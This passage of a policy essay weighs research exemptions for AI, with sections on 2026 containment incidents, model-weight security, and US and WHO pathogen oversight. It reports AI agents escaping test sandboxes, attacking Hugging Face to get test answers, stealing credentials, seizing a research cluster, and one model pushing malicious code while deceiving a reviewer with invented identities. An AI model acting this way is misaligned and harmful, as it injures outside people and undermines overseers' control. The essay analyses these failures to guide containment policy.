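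With a positive margin, researchers can prove that a project's gain is small enough, but small gains add up. Anthropic's best internal models rose from 175.8 on its index in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, or about one point every nine days. At that pace, twenty exempt projects that each added 0.9 points could together add five months of progress. A regulator willing to accept a total of 3 points a year from those twenty projects could allow each only 0.15. If the noise on the index were again 1.5 points, each project would need more than 1,200 runs of each kind to prove it had stayed within that limit.

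It would be more practical to test all the approved methods together. Once a year, outside testers could train a few models with every method from the exempt projects and a few with none. If the true combined gain is zero, four runs of each kind would be enough to show that it is below 3 points. The test would also reveal gains from combinations of methods, which separate tests miss. The results would come too late to stop the project responsible, but the regulator could use them to decide whether to tighten next year's margin. The testers would need to work under strict containment, since they would be building the most efficient model that the exempt research makes possible.

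The remaining option is to allow a capability gain if the benefit to safety is greater. RLHF could have qualified openly only under this standard, since its purpose was to make AI systems better at doing what people want. But the gain and the benefit are hard to compare. Suppose experts agreed that RLHF had saved ten weeks of later alignment work. It would pass on Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT accelerated AI by one to four weeks, even if RLHF caused all of that acceleration. On Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, RLHF would pass if it caused half the acceleration, but if it caused all of it, it would fail at the upper end of the range. Christiano and Habryka had this argument after ChatGPT came out, while a regulator would have had to settle it in 2017, when the only evidence was a few Atari games and a simulated backflip.

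A regulator could apply the margin to routine projects and compare benefits only for the few whose applicants expect to exceed it. Those applicants should state in advance how large a gain they expect, at what scale it would appear, and which safety question they cannot answer without it. A court could later compare that plan with what the laboratory did, as the International Court of Justice did with Japan's whaling programme. If the gain is unexpectedly large, the regulator should suspend the permission even if the researchers were honest, because the method is just as useful to anyone who obtains it.

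## Safety tests that reached the outside world in 2026

An exempt laboratory can do harm without making AI more capable, because the model it is studying may affect people outside the laboratory. This happened in July 2026 at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and at OpenAI, while both were testing how well models carry out cyberattacks. Most of the proposed exemptions would allow this kind of dangerous-capability research.

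### A British test with the internet switched on

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. Staff tested seven models in 122 runs. They gave the agents internet access, both to let them download tools and because a human attacker would have it. They also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most each model could do.

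In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

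The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier models.

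AISI now requires a reason for giving a test internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that staff have searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour.

A trial of only a few runs could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. If the runs were independent, a trial of five would have shown no unauthorised action 31% of the time for Mythos 5 and 87% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator should therefore not accept a few clean runs as a reason to relax containment.

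### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws, to decide what safeguards its models would need. It had tried to keep the agents offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked on isolated virtual computers without the full safeguards that customers' models have. They were supposed to reach only one shared service, which supplied software packages. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

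The agents found flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained some private data and login credentials, and they copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used four accounts on four other services. They also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

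Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and staff made the connection to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the package service, and the security team repaired it and let the cyber tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI used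 what it learned from the incident to improve them. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July but did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

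In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during Anthropic tests built by the same partner company. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three of the incidents. That search left out some tests that nobody realised had been online. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, which took place in January, only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

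### Weights, actions and findings

A research exemption may need rules to contain a model's weights, its actions and the findings about it. The weights are the model's parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. The actions are whatever the model does through the tools and networks it can reach. The findings are what researchers learn, such as how to detect deception or train a model for less money, or how a model could help make a weapon.

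All of these incidents were failures to contain agents' actions, and an air gap would have kept those actions from reaching outsiders. AISI's agents would have had no internet access to misuse. OpenAI's agents could still have attacked the company's internal systems, but not Hugging Face. The Anthropic incidents show why physical separation is safer than a software setting, since one wrong setting can put a test online only if the computer has a physical connection. An air gap does not stop agents from working together or tampering with other experiments on the same network, so a laboratory also needs barriers between its own systems.

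An air gap protects the weights too, and a limit on outgoing data adds a second defence. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose hardware that restricts how fast data can leave the area where the weights are kept. They wrote the draft standard for a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. With such a limit,

time to copy a model = size of its weights ÷ permitted rate.

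Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total, and the connection is limited to 10 kilobytes a second. Copying the model out would take more than six years, but the same connection could carry over 800 megabytes of results a day, which is more text than the staff could read. The protection is much weaker for small models, since copying out a 6.9-billion-parameter model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would take only 16 days.

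A page that explains a better training method is about 3 kilobytes and could leave in a third of a second. Any limit that lets researchers report their results will also let that page through, and a researcher could also memorise it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts consulted for the study thought even weak attackers could feasibly get it by exploiting people.

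Keeping every finding secret would also defeat the purpose of the exemption, and some people outside need the results urgently. AISI had to warn GitHub, where programmers share the code that its agents had targeted, and OpenAI had to tell the maker of the package service about the flaws. Warnings to people at risk should go out immediately, and other findings should go through review. The reviewers would release a way to detect deception in models but hold back a cheaper way to train them. Some findings will do both, and an air gap does not help reviewers decide whether to release those.

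### What an air-gapped laboratory would need

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels for model weights, one for each of five kinds of attacker. The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues uses the same five kinds and adds measures for protecting findings. The table lists some of these measures.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection for findings |
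|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Air-gapped networks; review of publications; strict travel rules |
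| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | No remote work; no one works in two top compartments; on-site housing |

For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

A laboratory at this level would be air-gapped. Its rooms would have no wireless devices and generally no windows, and shielding would block the faint radio signals that computers give off. The weights would sit in a separate enclave inside the network, where only tested and digitally signed code could run. Interpretability researchers need direct access to the weights, so they would work under these rules. A researcher who now tries twenty small changes to a program in an afternoon would have to wait for each version to pass testing.

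Data from outside would first go to a separate staging area for screening, in case someone had planted material to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no known screening method is reliable against a sophisticated attacker. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A research laboratory that used an inward diode would need a separate channel to send results out, and reviewers could check the results there.

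The secure area would be hard to staff. Only people with the highest clearance could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be there at all times. Keeping one area open day and night would take 336 hours of work a week (2 × 168), or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, not counting holiday cover. The laboratory would also have to rescreen them about every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough on its own to protect against the most capable states, so the government might have to help.

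The laboratory would need complete logs, stored where neither the agents nor the research team could change them. Inspectors should check both the logs and the physical connections, because Anthropic's first search missed tests that its staff wrongly believed were offline. Inspectors would also need a standard to work from. The legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* summarises a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, that describes how AI data centres work and where they are vulnerable.

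The draft standard for level 5 mainly covers theft and sabotage by people. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the same defences to work against a misaligned model, but this first version has no measures specifically for that threat. A regulator could not adopt it as it stands for exempt research, since the model was the attacker in every 2026 incident.

### The price of isolation

Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale facilities at that level would cost tens of billions of dollars. The largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without an exemption costs about $1 million, so the facility would cost more than ten thousand times as much as the run. At that cost, only a few shared laboratories could exist, and perhaps only one, as in the MAGIC proposal.

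Nevo suggests starting with small pilot facilities that can run models but not pre-train them. RAND thinks that secure centres for running models could be built today with proven technology, though their fixed software and limited connections would restrict their use. Such a centre would suit tests of a finished model, but it would be a poor place to develop new training methods because researchers would constantly need to change the software.

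Most exempt research does not need level 5. A foreign intelligence agency has little reason to steal a small model that contains less information about weapons than models people can already download. A model trained to be as good as possible at cyberattacks needs much stronger protection, even if it took less computation to train. The required level should depend on how much damage the model or the findings could do, much as virus laboratories reserve maximum containment for the most dangerous work. But a regulator that sets the level too low may not find out until a model or finding has escaped.

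High levels of isolation would also exclude most academics. A visiting doctoral student would need a constant escort with top clearance and could not publish freely, and a foreign student might never get clearance. Outsiders could instead send in experiments for the laboratory's staff to check and run. The laboratory would return summary results, and the students would never handle the weights. This would work well for a fixed set of tests but badly for exploratory research, in which researchers use each result to decide what to ask next.

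Some research loses nothing when it goes offline, while other research depends on people or systems outside:

| Research | What it needs from outside | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Nothing, once the model is inside | None needed |
| Alignment training | New data | Screened copies |
| Tests of cyberattack ability | Software tools and realistic targets | Stored copies of the tools; simulated networks |
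| Tests of whether a model can deceive people | Human participants | Volunteers inside the facility; simulated people |
| Studies of how customers use a model | Records of real use | Copied and anonymised records |

Software should come from stored copies rather than a live service that fetches it on request. OpenAI's agents got out through its live package service.

Simulated targets are the most doubtful substitute, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. After its own incident, AISI rebuilt the original test as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in the real incident, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real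 people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

These results strengthen the case for testing models in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may not be real. Good behaviour in a simulation is much weaker evidence of alignment, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. Researchers in an offline laboratory can therefore show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe.

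A few tests may still need a live connection, for instance to find out whether a model can attack a system that changes during the attack. The researcher should have to show that no simulation would answer the question. The permission should name the systems that the agents may reach, and it should require the consent of those systems' owners and a person watching who can cut the connection. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), sets a sensible minimum: a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

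### When to suspend or revoke permission

Misbehaviour inside the laboratory should not be enough to suspend an exemption, because dangerous-capability research often sets out to produce it. What matters is whether the containment failed. The 2026 incidents suggest four events that should automatically suspend an experiment and any others that use the same containment:

1. *A model reaches a system outside its permitted area, even if it does no harm.* Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May, about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.
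2. *Staff cannot explain a serious alert within a set time.* OpenAI's own limit of 30 minutes seems reasonable, since agents can do a lot of damage in an afternoon.
3. *An outsider discovers the problem first.* This shows that the laboratory's monitoring has failed, whatever else went wrong.
4. *The laboratory finds that its monitoring or logs did not cover a test.* Without records, nobody can rule out an incident.

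Harm would be a bad trigger because it depends too much on luck. If the reviewer in the AISI incident had been tired and approved the code, people outside the laboratory might have been hurt, even though the laboratory's mistakes would have been the same.

The laboratory should have to prove that restarting the tests is safe. After the package service failed in early July, OpenAI's staff fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways out. A regulator should ask the laboratory to explain why the containment failed and to have the repaired system tested by people who did not build it. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

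Investigators also need the right to decide what they examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and reports that OpenAI set the limit. Both periods leave out the warning in late May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July, two of the events a regulator would most want to understand.

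An exemption should be revoked when the laboratory can no longer be trusted with it. Good grounds would be hiding an incident, ignoring a known breach, running tests outside the approved plan, or letting the same failure happen again after claiming to have fixed it. An honest accident should lead only to suspension. If laboratories lost their exemptions over every reported incident, staff would have a strong reason not to look for incidents, and Anthropic would have been unwise to search 481 million transcripts. Laboratories that find and report their own failures should therefore be treated more leniently than those whose failures somebody else discovers.

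The order should also specify what happens to the model. Deleting it immediately would destroy evidence that investigators need, while leaving it in use would risk a second incident. OpenAI's choice to deactivate and encrypt its research model is a good default, but under an exemption the regulator should hold the encryption key until the investigation ends. If the permission is then revoked, the laboratory should have to delete every copy of the model, its checkpoints, and any models trained from it.

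## Research on dangerous viruses: the US funding pause and the WHO smallpox programme

Laboratories that study dangerous viruses have accidents, and governments have spent decades deciding which of that research may continue. In October 2014 the United States stopped funding certain experiments on influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Officials expected to have new rules within a year, but the pause lasted more than three years. The World Health Organization (WHO) supervises research on live smallpox virus, which is still going on under a permission that was supposed to end by 2002.

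### What the United States stopped funding

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. Scientists use it to study how a virus in nature might become able to cause a pandemic, but an accident could release the virus they have made. Bird flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in early 2012. In 2014 a series of accidents in federal laboratories led the White House to act.

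The U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for any project that it could reasonably expect to make an influenza, SARS or MERS virus more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them by the respiratory route. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Contractors had to stop work that met this definition, but the pause was voluntary for scientists who already held grants, as the U.S. government explained in a list of questions and answers. Experiments on isolated genes, computer modelling and ordinary flu surveillance could continue.

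The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Scientists applied to the official who managed their grant. Agency staff first considered whether the pause covered the experiment, then whether the experiment met the test of urgency. No outside expert had to take part, and the clause set no end date for exemptions.

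The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects and asked the scientists to determine whether the pause applied to them. The final number was 21 projects, and 10 of them received exemptions over the following years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Nearly half is a high success rate for a test of urgent necessity. The agencies may have applied the test generously, or the pause's definition may have covered work that public health needed. All 10 exemptions were for research on influenza or MERS, and MERS was still infecting people at the time, so the second explanation is at least partly right.

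The plan allowed six months for advisers to deliberate and three more to write a policy. The process took 38 months, until December 2017. Even then, the remaining scientists had to submit their proposals again, and some of the research was out of date by then, as Discover reported.

### Four reviews in seven years

A much narrower review framework, P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight), replaced the pause. The pause had covered changes that made a virus more harmful *or* more transmissible, while the framework covered only research likely to produce a pathogen that was *both* highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It also excluded surveillance and vaccine production.

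As a result, the panel at the US health department had little to do. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's emergency preparedness office, lists four projects. Two were bird flu studies that had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost their gain-of-function money in the pause. NIH referred them to the panel in 2018. The panel asked for changes, found that no safer method would answer the question equally well, and approved both. The money arrived in 2019. The scientists on one of the studies had waited more than four years for permission and could use it for less than two, because their funding ended in August 2020.

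The panel rejected the gain-of-function part of the other two projects, which NIH referred in 2019 and 2024, but it reviewed only what the funding agency sent. The agency that had already judged a project worth funding also decided whether anyone else should examine its dangers. There may have been only four referrals because few scientists proposed such work, or because the agency overlooked much of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department did not always publish key information about its reviews, so the public could not tell which explanation was right.

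Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) blamed loopholes in the rules for unnecessarily risky experiments. The COVID-19 pandemic had drawn attention to American-funded studies in Wuhan that altered bat viruses. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that was broader than the existing rules but narrower than an earlier proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had called the 2014 pause "really excellent news", gave the new policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the government would not publish details of the risky projects.

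### A wider definition

In May 2025, the month the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it, so nobody found out how well it worked. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* stopped new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The restricted research now included work that made any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be significant.

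That July, NIH suspended 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Reason (2025) reported that even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list because it included bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. The 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus, so it would not have affected any of the tuberculosis projects.

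The definition's wording was only partly responsible for the length of the list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH explained that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified every project that might qualify and then removed those they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director ruled that the staff should not have made that judgement and ordered the full list paused. The same definition could have produced a much shorter list if the specialists had made the final decision.

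The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the government took 441. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it evade immunity or treatment, enabling it to infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project "has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these, and the result could seriously harm society, the research counts as dangerous and no federal agency may fund it. If experts see only a "non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome, the research counts as *potentially* dangerous, and an agency may fund it after a review.

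Suppose experts see a 10% chance that a modified bacterium will spread more easily. That chance is certainly more than trivial, but the policy does not explain whether it is substantial, and the answer determines whether the research is reviewed or banned. An exemption for AI research "not expected to advance capabilities" would have the same problem.

For research that is only potentially dangerous, the procedure is strict:

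1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project meets either definition.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits, and to write a plan that keeps the work out of the banned class.
3. A national review body makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security.
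4. The institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.
5. If the work seems to have entered the banned class after all, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current funding and eligibility for new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This penalty gives laboratories a strong reason to watch their results closely, but also a reason to choose another subject.

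The policy has no equivalent of the 2014 exemption clause, and an emergency speeds up the review but does not lift the ban. A footnote to the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research instead requires reviewers to weigh possible contributions to medicines and vaccines against the harm to society. A vaccine project can therefore proceed only if officials decide that it falls outside the definition. It would have been more honest to exempt such projects openly, because someone would have had to explain in writing why the benefit justified the danger.

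| Rule | Research it restricts | Projects affected | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | 21 | 10 received exemptions |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | Creating pathogens both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | 4 | 2 approved with changes; 2 refused in whole or part |
| Executive order, 2025 | Making any infectious agent or toxin more dangerous | 40 at NIH | All suspended |
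| Policy of July 2026 | Seven outcomes in any biological agent | Not yet known | Ban or review |

Most of the changes in the third column are to the definition. A careful review could still allow a project in the restricted class to proceed, but far more projects avoided restrictions because a definition left them out.

The new policy does deal with the main weakness of P3CO. Funding agencies must send the review body the written statements about possible gain-of-function research, including those in which the researcher denies that the project qualifies. The body may audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. A laboratory that mislabels one proposal has at most a 25% chance of an audit. If it mislabels three, the chance of at least one audit can reach 58% (1 − 0.75³).

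As of late 2026, however, the review body barely exists. In December, ASPR's page still listed details as coming "at a later date". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* keeps the suspended projects on hold until NIH has its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage (until mid-November) and 180 days in another (until mid-January). Some of the tuberculosis researchers have now waited about a year and a half, though no one has found their work dangerous.

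Scientists also worry about work that has not been suspended. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warns that the broad categories would impede the response to outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is intended to discourage all infectious disease research. Surveillance faces a separate restriction. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but forbade it to look for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers object that finding such viruses is part of the network's job.

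Lipsitch, who has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, is unsure what this policy will do. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says the ways of carrying it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The ban also covers only federal money, so dangerous work funded in other ways can escape it. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from rules on certain listed pathogens. Under the new policy, institutions that take federal money are asked to report their privately funded gain-of-function work, but everyone else is only encouraged to adopt its procedures. Threatening to withdraw grants would achieve even less in AI, where private companies fund most frontier research.

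### Live smallpox virus in two laboratories

In June 2014, a few months before the pause, staff at an American facility found 16 decades-old vials labelled as smallpox virus or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus. WHO had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and in the mid-1980s had brought all known stocks together at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Russia, so no other facility should have had any. CDC tested the vials and destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

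WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the rules for research at the two repositories:

- WHO must give permission before any project with live virus begins.
- The work must take place in a maximum containment laboratory at CDC or VECTOR.
- Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce it from DNA.
- No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's DNA.

An advisory committee assesses the proposals, and WHO's permanent staff approve them. According to WHO, the committee has 17 members, including scientists from Brazil, Pakistan, China and the Republic of the Congo, and each repository also sends a representative. One member is a retired director of a CDC division that deals with dangerous pathogens. So few people have worked on live smallpox that the committee could hardly avoid including people from the field it oversees, and an AI regulator would have the same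 difficulty.

This is much closer supervision than American scientists had under P3CO, because every project needs approval, but it may be less demanding than it sounds. In 2018 the committee assessed ten projects, all already under way, and WHO approved all ten. According to WHO, every live-virus proposal that the scientific subcommittee approved for 2013–14 was a request to extend existing work.

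International teams inspect each repository about every two years, using a standard that covers 16 elements of laboratory safety. Each time, they have found the virus secure and recommended improvements. The inspections continued after the United States withdrew from WHO, a move that CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced on 22 January. Experts had feared that WHO would lose its oversight of the American stock, but its inspectors were in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May, WHO (2026) reports. The withdrawal still reduced American involvement in the programme. CDC staff used to join the inspections in Russia, and the United States no longer has a voice in decisions about either stock, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026).

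The 20% limit on DNA is weaker than the containment of the virus. It came from the advisory committee, and according to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, some researchers found it controversial from the start. The limit applies only to physical material, as the fixed quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention do, so like an air gap it does not stop findings from spreading. The committee has also recommended that the repositories finish sequencing their samples and publish the results. The limit binds laboratories only where a government has written WHO's recommendations into law.

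### The date for destroying the virus

WHO's member states have agreed since the 1990s that the remaining virus should be destroyed. They have never settled when:

- **1993:** The first date for destruction passed, as Grant, in *WHO punts on smallpox*, recalls.
- **1996:** The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set a new date, subject to confirmation.
- **1999:** The Assembly allowed the repositories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and planned to review the matter every year.
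- **2002:** It extended the permission without a final date, on condition that all research had a time limit and a definite goal.
- **2011:** After a major review, it reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed and again set no date.
- **2019:** It noted a proposal to extend the research by up to five years.
- **2024:** It endorsed keeping the virus, and planned its next review for 2029 or sooner.

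The temporary permission of 1999 was meant to last three years, but by 2029 it will have lasted thirty. The reviews, which used to be annual, now take place every five years.

The purpose of the research has changed. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records that in 1999 the Assembly wanted experts to establish what research, "if any", was needed before countries could agree on a date for destroying the virus. The research was then a step towards ending the exemption. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the virus should now be kept to continue the research and to "advance further public health benefit". This purpose could justify keeping the virus indefinitely, because a research programme is unlikely to run out of possible benefits.

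### What the research has produced

The clearest success is tecovirimat, which in July 2018 became the first drug approved in the United States to treat smallpox. Russia licensed VECTOR's drug, NIOCH-14, and its vaccine, OrthopoxVac, in late 2022, according to *Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling of Smallpox* (Lewis, 2023). The two centres have also developed diagnostic tests and sequenced many of their samples.

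These products proved useful against mpox, a disease caused by a virus related to smallpox. Mpox began to spread around the world in May 2022, and by the start of 2024 laboratories had confirmed over 92,000 cases in 116 countries. Several countries used smallpox vaccines and drugs against it. WHO's *根除天花* (2024), a report to its Executive Board, treats this as evidence that years of preparing for smallpox have been worthwhile.

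It is weaker evidence that anyone needed the live smallpox virus. LC16, one of the vaccines that regulators approved for mpox in 2022, had been licensed in Japan since 1975. In 2018, most members of WHO's own committee thought that vaccine research no longer required live virus beyond the studies already approved, and they were divided over diagnostic tests. Developing antiviral drugs was the only purpose for which a majority still wanted it.

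The case for drugs is fairly strong. Tecovirimat and NIOCH-14 work in similar ways, so a virus that became resistant to one might resist both. A small proportion of mpox patients on long courses of tecovirimat, especially people with weak immune systems, have already developed resistant infections. The committee would like a drug that works differently, but another candidate, brincidofovir, has safety problems that may prevent wide use.

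By 2023 the committee had expanded its list of essential work to include newer kinds of vaccine, such as mRNA vaccines, and concluded that live virus was still essential for carrying out its recommendations. It pointed to falling immunity in the population, the lessons of COVID-19, and advances in synthetic biology that could let someone recreate the virus. These changes are real, but if the list of research goals can grow whenever the world changes, the Assembly will have no natural point at which to stop.

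Campaigners noticed this tendency early. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, objected that the number of projects was growing even though the major review of 2011 had in effect found the programme nearly complete. The movement's *Smallpox eradication* argues that no repository is free from risk. It also claims, wrongly, that if governments had destroyed the virus in 1996, nobody could recreate it now, because nobody had sequenced it by then. Scientists had published complete sequences by the mid-1990s.

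If someone could recreate the virus with synthetic biology, destroying the stocks would not remove the threat, and the world would still need drugs. But keeping the stocks would still risk an accident. Destruction would also require trust, and in 2014 The Independent described doubts about whether Russia and the United States could rely on each other to destroy everything. The forgotten vials gave those doubts some support, since a country can be wrong about its own stocks without lying. Confirming that a laboratory has deleted every copy of an AI model would be harder still.

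### Why both deadlines slipped

The US funding pause and the exemption for smallpox research were both meant to be temporary, but they stayed in force far past their deadlines. Because the pause restricted research, scientists lost time while officials worked on a policy, whereas the smallpox exemption let scientists keep working while governments failed to agree.

The two also differ in who decides and how often. During the pause, one agency head could exempt a project, and the clause did not require anyone to review the exemption later. P3CO added a panel, but a project needed its approval only once. WHO has a committee that examines projects every year and an Assembly that decides whether the programme should continue. WHO's arrangement is better in principle, but its annual reviews have dealt mainly with whether each project is still useful. The harder question of whether the exemption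 should end has gone to the Assembly, which has more than 190 member countries and prefers consensus.

Individual projects in the programme end when a drug is licensed or a trial finishes. The permission to keep the virus has not ended, because meeting a goal has no automatic effect on it. The Assembly could have tied each renewal to a closed list of products. WHO would then have had to justify a new permission for mRNA vaccines instead of adding them to an old one.

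Even a firm date might not have been enough, because when the 1999 permission approached its limit, CDC and VECTOR held the virus, and WHO would have had to rely on their governments to destroy it. An AI regulator that held part of the encryption key for an exempt model would be in a stronger position, as long as the laboratory had no other copy of the model.

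## The Chemical Weapons Convention: fixed quantities for permitted research

The smallpox exemption depends on a committee that judges each project and on an end date that keeps being postponed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons since 1997, has neither. Each of its 193 member states may make small amounts of the deadliest agents indefinitely for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, subject mainly to a limit on weight.

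These agents are on a list called Schedule 1. UK government guidance (2016) describes them as chemicals that countries have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no legitimate use. They include the nerve agents sarin and VX, as well as sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. Scientists need real samples to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. A few are also medicines. Nitrogen mustard was one of the first chemotherapy drugs, and doctors still use it against a cancer that affects the skin.

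### One tonne per country

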